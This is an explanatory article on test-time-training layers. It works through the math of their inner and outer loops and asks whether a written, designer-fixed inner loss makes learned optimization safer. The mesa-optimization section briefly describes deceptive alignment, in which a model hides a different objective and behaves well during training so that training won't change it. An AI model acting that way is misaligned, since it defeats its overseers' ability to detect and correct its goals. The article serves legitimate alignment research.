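# Test-time-training layers and the safety value of an explicit, designer-fixed inner loss

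## What is a test-time-training layer, and why might its written loss matter for safety?

A test-time-training layer, or TTT layer, is a part of a neural network whose memory is itself a small model. The small model keeps learning while the network is in use, by a procedure that engineers wrote into the network's code. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed the design in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* so that language models could handle long texts with less computation. The design is also relevant to an older concern in AI safety, that training may leave a network with a goal that nobody chose and that is hard to find. The formula behind a TTT layer's learning, by contrast, can be read directly in the code.

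### A memory that learns

A sequence model reads a series of items in order and produces an output at each position. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words) and each output is a prediction of the next token. The network is a stack of layers, some of which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The information such a layer carries is called its hidden state.

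Self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism, stores an entry for every token so far and scans all of them at each new token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer instead updates a hidden state of fixed size. This keeps the work per token constant, but the layer has to compress thousands of tokens into the same space. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of this compression using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The perplexity of Mamba, a modern recurrent design, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while a transformer's kept falling up to 32,000.

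Test-time-training layers borrow a method from ordinary training. A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a formula that turns the network's error on an example into a single number, and then change the weights to lower that number. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and a gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a model with one weight, *w*, predicts 2*w* where the right answer is 6. At *w* = 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and the gradient is −16. A step of size 0.05 subtracts 0.05 × −16 from *w*, which raises it to 1.8 and reduces the squared error to 5.76.

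In self-supervised learning, the data already contain the right answers, so people usually don't have to supply them. Language models learn this way by predicting the next word of a sentence, and in doing so they compress a great deal of the internet into a fixed number of weights. A recurrent layer needs the same kind of compression, so Sun and colleagues made its hidden state the weights of a small model and made each update a gradient step on a self-supervised loss. They built one version in which the small model is a single matrix and another in which it is a two-layer network, and tested both inside language models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Like the transformer, both versions kept lowering perplexity as the context grew past the point where Mamba stalled.

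From each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query, which are lists of numbers produced by three learned projections. The small model trains with the key as input and the value as target, and the layer's output is whatever the updated small model returns for the query. NVIDIA's short primer on the subject calls the training loss a key-value binding loss and writes it as $\|f(k) - v\|^2$, the squared distance between the value and the small model's output for the key.

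### The inner loop and the outer loop

A network with TTT layers learns in two nested processes. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the inner loop updates the small model, and the outer loop is the ordinary training of the larger network. The weights that the inner loop changes are the fast weights, *W*.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The fast weights *W* in each TTT layer | The rest of the network's weights, including the projections for key, value and query |
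| One piece of data | A token | A whole sequence |
| Training set | The sequence at hand | A large collection of sequences, such as books |
| Objective | The inner loss, a reconstruction error | Usually next-token prediction |
| When it runs | In training and in use | In training only |

During training, the inner loop runs inside the outer loop. The network reads a training text, updating its fast weights as it processes the tokens, and the outer loop then adjusts everything else to improve the predictions made along the way. After training, the outer-loop weights stay fixed, but the inner loop still runs on every text a user supplies. The fast weights reset to the same initial values for each new sequence, so this memory lasts for only one text.

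The idea of fast weights goes back to the 1980s, and TTT layers have close relatives in wide use. Many of these apply the delta rule, which subtracts what the memory currently returns for a key before writing the new value. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) points out that the delta rule in one such layer, Gated DeltaNet, is the same operation as a gradient step on a linear model, repeated at every token, with learned gates that control its strength. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its announcement described a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of an earlier model, Kimi Linear. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) analyses Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet together, as fast-weight memories that each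 follow a local objective. So the questions that TTT layers raise about learning during use apply, at least in part, to some very large models that have already been released.

### Objectives that training finds

Sun and colleagues describe the inner loop as "one level below" regular training. Five years earlier, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had coined the term "mesa-optimization" for optimization at that level, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They were concerned that training might produce a network that itself runs an optimization process, with its own objective.

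Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies and so on) for those that score high on an objective function represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Ordinary training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. They call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select among networks the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix that they gloss as "below", in contrast to "meta". The mesa-objective is the criterion that network uses to select among its own possible outputs.

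Programmers specify the base objective. They do not specify the mesa-objective, which is simply whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two as a pair of nested maximizations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

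Here $\theta$ are the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the behaviour they produce. Training scores that behaviour, which the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ shapes, but the left-hand formula does not measure the mesa-objective directly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the two objectives therefore only have to agree on the training data.

On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger illustrated the gap with mazes. Suppose engineers reward a model for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may head for the end or, just as competently, for the arrow. Its behaviour in training doesn't show which it will do, because the arrow and the end were always in the same place. Hubinger and colleagues call closing this gap between base objective and mesa-objective the inner alignment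 problem. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what people want.) In the worst case they describe, deceptive alignment, the model has a different objective, recognises that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change that objective.

A bad objective could still cause harm in a system that keeps learning during use, even if further training could correct it. Hubinger argued on AXRP that the model still has to act on each new input before any correction arrives, and that some mistakes may be too large to undo. TTT layers give a further reason for caution, because the inner loop trains a memory on the inner loss, and no step of that loop checks the network's behavior against what its designers wanted.

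Why would training produce a mesa-optimizer at all? Part of the answer is that search is a compact way to cope with variety. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which a network faces *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a total amount *P* of optimization to spend, and a network able to do an amount *x* of optimization for itself costs *f(x)* of that total. What each situation receives is then

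$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training must divide its remaining effort among all *N* situations, but the network can apply all of its own effort, *x*, to each situation it meets. As *N* grows, training has less effort for each situation while *x* stays the same, so optimizing during use becomes more effective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that this model makes many questionable assumptions. It also describes the work as speculative and holds that no machine learning system of 2019 produced a dangerous mesa-optimizer.

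### The argument for writing the objective down

The same paper suggests a possible remedy. If engineers build a strong optimizer into the architecture, learning another one in the weights would improve performance less. Engineers may also be able to specify or train the built-in optimizer's mesa-objective directly. The paper's main example is the hand-written tree search in systems that play Go and chess, but a footnote mentions a planning network with built-in gradient descent, which is fairly similar in concept to a TTT layer.

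Under these definitions, the inner loop of a TTT layer is an optimizer, because it is a learning algorithm that searches through possible weights, but not a mesa-optimizer, because engineers put it there and gave it a loss. Despite its name, the "mesa-layer" in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) was also designed by engineers, who built it around a least-squares problem.

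The safety argument assumes that optimization during use will happen whether or not safety researchers want it. This assumption is reasonable because varied tasks favor such optimization and current research is moving toward it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment and describes the line between training and use as dissolving.

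If that is where things are heading, engineers will have to choose what networks optimize for, because they can no longer avoid optimization. An objective that exists only in trained weights is hard to identify. Behaviour in training cannot settle what it is, as the mazes show, and extracting it from the weights is itself a research problem. People can read a written loss before the system runs and compute its value at every step while it runs. If the loss is also narrow, even a very effective optimizer achieves something modest by lowering it, such as a closer match between two lists of numbers inside one layer. If neither training nor use can alter the loss, the system keeps using the objective that reviewers approved. Building a good optimizer into the architecture may also relieve some of the pressure that would otherwise produce a hidden one. So if a network is going to optimize for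 something during use, the objective should be written down, narrow and fixed by its designers.

The argument has force because it is comparative. A defender only has to show that optimizing for a known, small objective is safer than optimizing for an unknown one, not that TTT layers are safe.

### Written down, narrow and designer-fixed

The conclusion bundles together three properties that can come apart.

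An objective is *written down*, or explicit, when an engineer can point to the line of code that states it, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour or weights. This is stricter than the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, who require an optimizer's objective to be explicitly represented somewhere inside the system but allow that it may be in weights no person can read. Code for a delta-rule layer is a borderline case when it contains only the update and not the loss, because a reader then has to recover the loss by algebra.

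An objective is *narrow* when it depends on a small, bounded set of quantities and lowering it requires no knowledge of, or influence over, anything else. The squared distance between a small model's answer and a value vector looks narrow in this sense. A loss can be explicit without being narrow. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses next-token prediction on the text in the model's context as its inner loss. Engineers chose that loss and anyone can read it, but almost any fact about the world may help predict some text, so the loss barely limits what the updated weights might come to contain.

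An objective is *designer-fixed* when engineers chose it before training and neither training nor use changes it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a hand-written search that maximizes the output of a separate model trained to predict reward. An engineer can point to exactly where the objective is in such a system, but it isn't designer-fixed, because training determined its content. A mesa-objective hidden in a network's weights isn't designer-fixed either, even if it never changes after training stops, because no designer chose it.

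The argument holds only if the loss that actually governs the layer has all three properties. Whether a TTT layer's inner loss has them depends on how the layer uses that loss and on how much of the loss's content comes from the outer loop. Even if the loss has all three, the layer might not do its work by lowering it, and a benign objective inside one layer might not restrain the much larger network around it, which could itself have become a mesa-optimizer.

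## How does the layer use its loss, step by step?

The inner loss is one line of a TTT layer's code, but its effect on the memory also depends on the small model, the step size and how often the layer computes new gradients.

### From a corrupted token to a key and a value

By the time a token reaches the layer it is a vector, or list of numbers: $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Sun and colleagues start by giving the small model $f$ a simple task, which is to reproduce $x_t$. With $x_t$ itself as input, the model could succeed by copying and would learn nothing about the text. So they corrupt the input into a damaged version, $\tilde{x}_t$, and use the loss

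$$\ell(W; x_t) = \| f(\tilde{x}_t; W) - x_t \|^2$$

To restore what the corruption removed, the small model has to exploit correlations among the numbers in $x_t$.

With this loss, engineers would have to decide how to corrupt each token and whether all of it is worth reconstructing. Sun and colleagues call the self-supervised task arguably the most important part of the method, because it determines what the fast weights learn from a text. Nobody knows in advance which reconstruction task will most help the network with its main task, predicting the next token, so Sun and colleagues replaced the hand-made corruption with projections (matrices that multiply the token's vector) and let the outer loop learn them.

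The first projection, $\theta_K$, produces the key, $k_t = \theta_K x_t$. The key has fewer numbers than the token, so it leaves out part of the token, as the corruption did. The second, $\theta_V$, produces the value, $v_t = \theta_V x_t$, which replaces the full token as the target because some of the token may not be worth remembering. The small model now accepts only vectors as short as the key, so the layer can't feed it $x_t$ to get an output. Instead, the layer feeds it the query, $q_t = \theta_Q x_t$, produced by a third projection, $\theta_Q$. Having a separate query also lets the layer store one aspect of a token and look up another. The resulting key-value binding loss is $\ell(W; x_t) = \| f(k_t; W) - v_t \|^2$, where the outer loop sets both the small model's input and its target.

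### One token through TTT-Linear

In TTT-Linear the small model is a square matrix $W$, so its answer to a key is the product $Wk$. (In the models that Sun and colleagues trained, a normalization step and a shortcut connection surround the matrix, but the arithmetic is easier to follow without them.) The layer processes a token in five steps:

1. Multiply $x_t$ by the three projections to get $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$.
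2. Compute the memory's current answer to the key, $W_{t-1}k_t$, and subtract the value to get the error.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, which is $2\,(W_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$.
4. Take a step of size $\eta$: $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$.
5. Output $z_t = W_t q_t$.

The product in step 3 is a grid with one row for each number in the error and one column for each number in the key. Each cell is its row's number times its column's number. Where the key has a zero, the whole column is zero, so the step doesn't change that column of $W$.

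The inner loop changes only $W$ and treats the projections as constants. If it could also change the projections, it could lower the loss without improving the memory. For instance, if it set $\theta_V$ to all zeros, every target would be zero, and a memory that always output zero would match every target.

In Sun and colleagues' sample code, a short class holds the projections and defines the loss, which is the mean squared error between the value and the small model's output for the key. The software library registers the projections as parameters for ordinary training. It doesn't register the small model, which is stored in a separate object and updated at each token by the layer's own code.

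### Writing twice to the same key

To see what these steps do to a memory, suppose each key and each value has two numbers, $W$ starts at zero, and the step size is 0.5. We also halve the loss, as Sun and colleagues do in an appendix, to cancel the 2 in the gradient.

The first token has key (1, 0) and value (0, 1). The empty memory answers (0, 0), so the error is (0, −1) and the halved loss is 0.5. The update is

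$$W_1 = 0 - 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Given the same key, the memory now returns (0, 0.5). The output has moved halfway to the value, and the loss has dropped to 0.125.

Now suppose a second token has the same key but the value (1, 0). The memory's output is (0, 0.5), so the error is (−1, 0.5). The update subtracts half of that error from the output, and the memory now returns (0.5, 0.25). This step has written half of the new value and erased half of what remained of the old one. When the key has length one, as here, each write moves the output a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the new value, so a step size of 1 would replace the old value completely.

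This update is the delta rule, which dates back to Widrow and Hoff (1960). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, built it into a layer now called DeltaNet and described it as a way of editing a memory. The layer looks up the old value for a key, blends it with the new value, removes the old one and writes the blend. With equal weights, blending (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.25), the same result as the gradient step. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explained that the edit is always exactly one gradient step on the halved squared error. DeltaNet is therefore TTT-Linear with an update at every token and without the normalization and shortcut.

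A fixed-size memory needs some way to remove old entries. Schlag and colleagues point out that such a memory can keep entries fully separate only if their keys are perpendicular, and there are only as many perpendicular directions as there are numbers in a key. In the example, the key (0, 1) is perpendicular to (1, 0) and still returns (0, 0). The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps (1, 0) and returns (0.3, 0.15), although no token has written to it. The smallest models in Sun and colleagues' experiments split 768 numbers among 12 parallel heads, which leaves 64 for each key. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore has 32 times as many keys as a head has perpendicular directions.

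The delta rule only partly solves this problem. It lets a new value replace an old one at the same key, but overlapping keys still interfere with each other. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this interference depends only on the overlap between keys, both for the delta rule and for a memory that simply adds entries.

### A loss that never corrects

Some layers use a different inner loss, the negative dot product of the memory's answer and the value:

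$$\ell(W; x_t) = -\, v_t \cdot (W k_t)$$

The gradient of this loss is $-v_t k_t^\top$, which doesn't contain $W$, so each step adds $\eta\, v_t k_t^\top$ to the memory regardless of what the memory holds. This is linear attention, whose memory is a running sum of value-key products. The table continues the example with two more writes of the second value.

| Value written to key (1, 0) | Answer afterwards, squared error | Answer afterwards, dot product |
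|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.125) | (1, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (0.875, 0.0625) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The first write gives the same answer under both losses because an empty memory has nothing to correct. After that, the squared-error memory approaches (1, 0) and the old value fades. The dot-product memory keeps the old 0.5 indefinitely and overshoots the new value. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why linear attention does worse than DeltaNet at retrieving earlier information. The squared error gives a larger correction when the memory is further off, while the dot-product gradient doesn't depend on the size of the error.

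The dot-product loss also has no minimum. In the last row of the table it is −1.5, lower than the −1 that a perfect answer of (1, 0) would give, so a wrong answer gets a lower loss than the right one. Anyone can read this loss in the code, but a reviewer who knew only that the layer had an explicit loss for binding keys to values could easily miss the problem.

Engineers can also work backwards from an update to a loss. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, lists ten update rules from the literature with a matching loss for each. Several of these rules shrink the whole memory slightly at every token so that old entries fade, which corresponds to a penalty on large weights in the matching loss. So a layer can have an inner loss even if nobody designed it around one. Starting from the loss is still useful in practice, because software can compute the gradient for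 any differentiable small model and engineers don't have to invent a new update rule for each.

### A neural network as the memory

TTT-MLP uses this freedom to make its small model a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network with two layers and a nonlinear function between them. The middle of the network is four times as wide as the input, so the network has about eight times as many fast weights as a square matrix of the input's width. The line of code for the loss doesn't change, but the gradient now runs back through both layers, and one step updates them together.

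TTT-MLP's larger memory is harder to reason about than a single matrix. With a single matrix, it is easy to work out how a write to one key changes the answer to another, because the change depends only on how much the keys overlap. In TTT-MLP, a write also alters the layer that processes every other key, so it can change the answers even for keys perpendicular to the one being written, and you would usually have to run a step to know its effect.

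TTT-MLP is more sensitive to step size than TTT-Linear. Sun and colleagues tried base step sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the largest that caused no instability, which was 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP. The layer multiplies the base step size by a learned factor between 0 and 1 that varies from token to token, so some tokens change the inner model's weights much more than others.

### Sixteen tokens at a time

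Each update in the basic procedure needs the weights left by the previous one, so the layer must process tokens one at a time. This underuses modern chips, which are fastest when they do many calculations at once. Sun and colleagues therefore group tokens into mini-batches of 16. The layer computes all 16 gradients at once, using the weights left by the previous mini-batch. Each token's output still includes the updates from that token and all earlier ones.

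This shortcut limits what the layer can correct. Suppose the first two writes in the example fall into the same mini-batch. The layer computes both gradients at $W = 0$, so the second write doesn't account for the first, and the memory returns (0.5, 0.5). A dot-product loss would give the same result, even though the code here uses the squared error. If the whole text is one mini-batch, no write corrects for an earlier one. Sun and colleagues prove that in this case, with a bare matrix, zero initial weights and a suitable step size, TTT-Linear is identical to linear attention. Two layers with the same loss code can therefore behave differently, so a reviewer also needs to read the update procedure.

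Smaller mini-batches give better predictions but run more slowly. In tests at 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues report that perplexity rises from about 11 to 11.6 as the mini-batch grows from one token to 2,048, with a value of 11.09 at 16 tokens. *Test-Time Training Done Right* reports that layers updating every 16 or 64 tokens often use less than 5% of a chip's computing capacity. Its own design updates once every 2,000 to one million tokens.

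A second technique, the dual form, speeds up the work within each mini-batch. For a bare matrix and the halved loss, the output can be rewritten as

$$z_t = W' q_t - \eta \sum_{s} (W' k_s - v_s)\,(k_s \cdot q_t)$$

where $W'$ is the matrix at the start of the mini-batch and $s$ runs over the tokens in the mini-batch up to $t$. Each of those tokens contributes its error, weighted by how well its key matches the current query. The chip can calculate this for all 16 tokens with a few large matrix multiplications, and training ran more than five times as fast on Sun and colleagues' hardware.

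The outputs are the same, but the layer never builds the 16 intermediate versions of $W$. Someone recording the fast weights while the layer read a 2,048-token prompt would get 128 snapshots, one per mini-batch. During generation, the model produces one token at a time and the layer computes each version of $W$ explicitly.

### How the outer loop trains through the inner loop

During training, the outer loop must compute how a small change to a projection would affect next-token prediction. Part of that effect is indirect, because a different $\theta_K$ would have given the small model different keys earlier in the text, and the memory's contents would now be different.

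To trace this, the outer loop differentiates through every inner update, including the gradient calculation inside it. This is possible because the inner gradient is itself an ordinary formula. For the first token in an empty memory, with the halved loss, the output works out as

$$z_1 = \eta\,(\theta_V x_1)\,\big(\theta_K x_1 \cdot \theta_Q x_1\big)$$

All three projections appear in this expression, and the outer loop can differentiate it with respect to each. Later outputs depend on the projections through a longer chain of updates, but the outer loop can differentiate them in the same way. Sun and colleagues describe this as taking "gradients of gradients", an established technique in meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn.

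The calculation takes a lot of memory because differentiating through the inner loop normally means storing $W$ after every token. Mini-batches cut this to one copy per 16 tokens. Sun and colleagues save more memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them later for the outer loop.

The outer loop scores only the next-token predictions, not the inner loss. The inner loss affects those predictions only through its gradient, so training favors projections whose updates help the network predict text, whether or not those updates leave the small model good at returning values for keys.

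### The inner loss along a text

Sun and colleagues checked whether the inner loss falls. In a model with 125 million parameters and 12 TTT layers, they averaged the loss at each position over test texts of 2,048 tokens. At each position they compared the loss under three sets of fast weights: the initial weights $W_0$, the weights just before the token's update, and the weights just after it.

One gradient step lowered the loss on the current token, though never to zero. The updated weights also fitted the current token better than the initial weights $W_0$ did, and this advantage grew over the course of the text. This is what one would expect if the memory were building up knowledge of the text rather than just fitting the latest token.

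The evidence is less clear in the middle layers, where all three losses rose as the text went on. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the token vectors, which grow steadily larger in those layers. The gap between the losses with the initial and updated weights still widened, but larger vectors could account for some of that even if the layer was learning no better. Someone monitoring the raw loss would see it climb even when nothing was wrong, and would need the comparison with $W_0$ to interpret it. This model also updated after every token, so the curves don't directly describe the models with mini-batches of 16.

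A lower inner loss does not guarantee a better model. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) found that extra inner steps reduced the loss but worsened performance. They also dispute that such layers work as key-value memories.

### First results in language modelling

Performance also matters here, because a readable loss would be of little use for safety in a layer too weak to deploy. Sun and colleagues completed their experiments by July 2024, so the results don't show how the layer compares with current models. They trained each design at four sizes. The smallest models were trained on 2.5 billion tokens of text, and the largest, with about 1.3 billion parameters, on 26 billion.

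With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer performed about equally on the Pile, a large collection of documents. On a collection of books, Mamba was slightly ahead of TTT-Linear at that length. Both TTT layers did better as the context grew, and they beat Mamba at 8,000 tokens on the Pile and at 32,000 on the books. The transformer still had good perplexity at 8,000 tokens but needed more computation.

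TTT-MLP had lower perplexity than TTT-Linear at every model size on the Pile, but it required more computation. When Sun and colleagues gave the two the same amount of computation, TTT-MLP was worse on short contexts and better on long ones. They attribute this to TTT-MLP's larger memory, which helps only when there is a lot to remember.

In the experiments on books, every type of model trained from scratch got worse once the context became too long for its size, though larger models could use longer contexts. The 32,000-token results are therefore weak evidence about much longer texts, where a fixed-size memory would be most useful.

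The claims also became more modest over time. In the abstract of their first version, Sun and colleagues wrote that both TTT layers "match or exceed the baselines" and that TTT-Linear was already faster than a transformer at 8,000 tokens. They dropped both statements from the revised abstract. In the revised paper's opening pages, they describe the 8,000-token perplexity as similar to Mamba's, but in the detailed results they still call the TTT layers significantly better. They also concede that small models more complex than a matrix can take substantially longer to run, and leave open whether the benefits will outweigh the extra running time.

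Other experiments used the same updates at larger scales. In June 2024, a month before Sun and colleagues' paper came out, Yang and colleagues reported training a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet that outperformed Mamba. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, almost four times as many as Sun and colleagues used for their largest models. In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) added TTT-MLP layers to an existing 5-billion-parameter video model, which needed more than 300,000 tokens of context for each one-minute video. In a human evaluation of 100 videos per method, their model led alternatives including Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet by 34 Elo points, which means that evaluators would prefer its video about 55% of the time.

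## Which parts of the loss do designers fix, and which does training choose?

Designers write a TTT layer's inner loss in code as $\| f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \|^2$, where the projections $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ turn a token into a key and a value. The code for the loss doesn't contain the numbers in these projections. The outer loop learns them, and they determine what the small model has to learn.

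### Two lists of ingredients

The table sorts the ingredients of the inner objective in Sun and colleagues' layer by where they come from.

| Designers choose | The outer loop learns |
|---|---|
| The form of the loss: squared distance between answer and value | The key projection $\theta_K$: what the memory looks things up by |
| The type of small model: a matrix or a two-layer network | The value projection $\theta_V$: what the memory should return |
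| The optimizer: plain gradient descent | The query projection $\theta_Q$: which entry the layer reads out |
| The mini-batch size: 16 tokens | The starting weights $W_0$ |
| The base step size: 1 for TTT-Linear, 0.1 for TTT-MLP | The vector $\theta_{lr}$, which scales the step size for each token |

Designers also limited the right-hand column. They made all three projections linear, and in the version they used for most experiments, the key and query share one projection.

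Even so, training supplies most of the detail. The smallest models have 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head has its own key and value projections, both 64 by 768 matrices, which together hold about 98,000 learned numbers. Because these projections differ between heads, the same line of code defines a different task in each of the 144 heads.

Sun and colleagues describe the projections as "hyper-parameters" of the inner loss, meaning settings that the inner loop takes as given. In their account, the possible projections define a family of reconstruction tasks, and the outer loop selects one. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) divide the ingredients similarly in *Test-time regression*, where they derive many kinds of sequence layer from three design choices: how much each key-value pair counts, what type of function serves as the memory, and which algorithm fits that function to the pairs. *Switching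 Linear Attention* (2026), which builds on their framework, adds that the resulting memory also depends on the particular keys and values.

### One loss, opposite memories

A small example shows how much the written loss leaves undetermined. Suppose a token's vector has four numbers. The first two, *a* = (1, 0), encode a person's name, and the last two, *b* = (0, 1), encode that person's phone number. The small model is a plain matrix that starts at zero, the step size is 0.5 and the loss is halved, as in the earlier example. The table shows what the memory returns after one write under four choices of projections.

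| Key keeps | Value keeps | Loss before the write | Answer to the name (1, 0) | Answer to the number (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Number | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Number | Name | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Name | Name | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Name | Nothing (all zeros) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With the projections in the top row, the memory works like a phone book, which gives the number for a name. Swapping the two projections makes it a reverse directory, which gives the name for a number. If both projections keep the name, the memory doesn't store the number. The code and the loss before the write are identical in all three cases.

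In the bottom row, every target is zero, which an empty memory already returns. The gradient is therefore zero at every token, so the memory stays empty for the whole text while the layer scores perfectly on the inner loss written in the code. Only the outer loop favours the phone book over the empty memory, and only if a phone book helps the network predict the next token.

The bottom row depends on the starting weights being zero. If $W_0$ instead already returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), one write with a target of zero halves that output to (0, 0.5), and further writes shrink it towards zero. The same value projection now makes the layer erase its initial output. The example also assumes that the small model is only a matrix. In the models that Sun and colleagues trained, a shortcut adds the key to the small model's output, so a small model with zero weights returns the key itself (provided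 the normalization step adds no offset). In those models, the layer stores nothing when the value equals the key.

### Starting weights and the gate

More generally, the starting weights $W_0$ belong in the objective because, through them, training determines which tokens change the memory. Each update is proportional to the error, so the layer writes little for a token whose value $W_0$ already predicts from its key. If $W_0$ gave every name the same default number, the memory would change only when someone's number differed from the default.

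Sun and colleagues chose to learn $W_0$ because the improvements they added afterwards didn't train stably without it. On its own, learning $W_0$ slightly worsened perplexity, from 15.23 to 15.27, in a model with 125 million parameters. In a 2023 manuscript, they had tried a related layer on image recognition, where learning $W_0$ raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.6%.

The step size also carries part of the goal. Sun and colleagues compute it separately for each token:

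$$\eta(x) = \eta_{\text{base}} \, \sigma(\theta_{lr} \cdot x)$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A token gets 98% of the base step size if the product $\theta_{lr} \cdot x$ is 4, but only 1.8% if it is −4, in which case it barely changes the memory. The learned vector $\theta_{lr}$ thus acts as a gate on what the layer writes. In the phone-book example, one gate could let through the numbers of businesses and block those of private individuals, while another could do the reverse with the same projections.

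It might seem natural to file the step size under the optimizer rather than the objective. But multiplying the step by the gate gives exactly the same update as multiplying the loss by it:

$$\eta(x)\,\nabla \ell(W; x) = \eta_{\text{base}} \, \nabla \big[\sigma(\theta_{lr} \cdot x)\, \ell(W; x)\big]$$

So the gate is also a weight on each token's loss. Wang and colleagues write their memory objective as a regression that weights each key-value pair by importance. A reviewer who treated the gate as a technical setting would miss that it helps determine which parts of a text the memory fits most closely. Replacing a constant step size with the learned gate also improved performance in Sun and colleagues' tests, reducing perplexity from 12.35 to 11.99.

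### From handmade tasks to learned ones

Test-time training began with tasks that people could specify completely. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for helping image classifiers cope with blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual pictures. The method rotates each test image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation. It takes ten gradient steps on this task, classifies the image and then discards the update. Prior training still supplies the starting weights and the part of the network that predicts the angle, but it does not affect the correct answer, because an image rotated by 90 degrees is labelled 90 whatever the network has learned.

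It was difficult to find a task that helped with the main task. In tests on video frames, the updates raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, compared with a network that had trained on both tasks but didn't update at test time. Accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that rotation is more meaningful for dogs and ships than for airplanes.

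In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) examined where the rotation task fails. It can be too easy in outdoor scenes, because the horizon shows which way is up. It can be too hard in pictures taken from above, such as many photographs of frogs and lizards, because every orientation looks equally plausible. On categories like these, training on rotations made recognition worse. The researchers instead hid 75% of the patches in each test image and trained the network to fill in the missing pixels. This helped even on the categories where rotation had hurt, and it raised accuracy under one kind of heavy noise from 17.4% to 30.5%. The researchers still designed this task by hand, with the image's pixels as its targets.

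In the 2023 manuscript, Sun and colleagues described this kind of task design as an art that relied on ingenuity and trial and error, and objected that ingenuity doesn't grow with data and computing power. They let the outer loop learn the task instead. Formally, the target was still the token's own vector, $x_i$, but the outer loop learned how to transform the input before it reached the small model and how to decode the small model's output.

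The decoder turned out to matter a great deal. With linear parts, starting weights of zero and one gradient step over *n* tokens, the memory becomes

$$W_1 = \frac{v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top + \dots + v_n k_n^\top}{n}$$

Here $k_i$ is token *i* after the learned input transformation, and $v_i$ is the same token multiplied by the decoder's weights. This is the sum of value-key products from linear attention, with the decoder's weights in place of the value projection. They appear there because the gradient passes through the decoder on its way back to the memory. As a result, the memory stored whatever part of the token the learned decoder selected, even though the written target was the whole token.

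By 2024 there was no separate decoder, and the value projection appeared explicitly in the loss. Sun and colleagues say the learned task is the biggest conceptual difference between their paper and earlier test-time training. For future work, they suggest more flexible projections and larger families of tasks, which would let training determine more of the objective.

In their 2023 manuscript, Sun and colleagues compare their inner loop with earlier research that explained transformers as running a known procedure, such as linear regression, on labelled examples. Their own objective is mostly learned, which they say makes it "less interpretable but more practical". This is awkward for the safety argument, because the attraction of a written loss was supposed to be that it is easy to interpret.

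### Is the loss designer-fixed?

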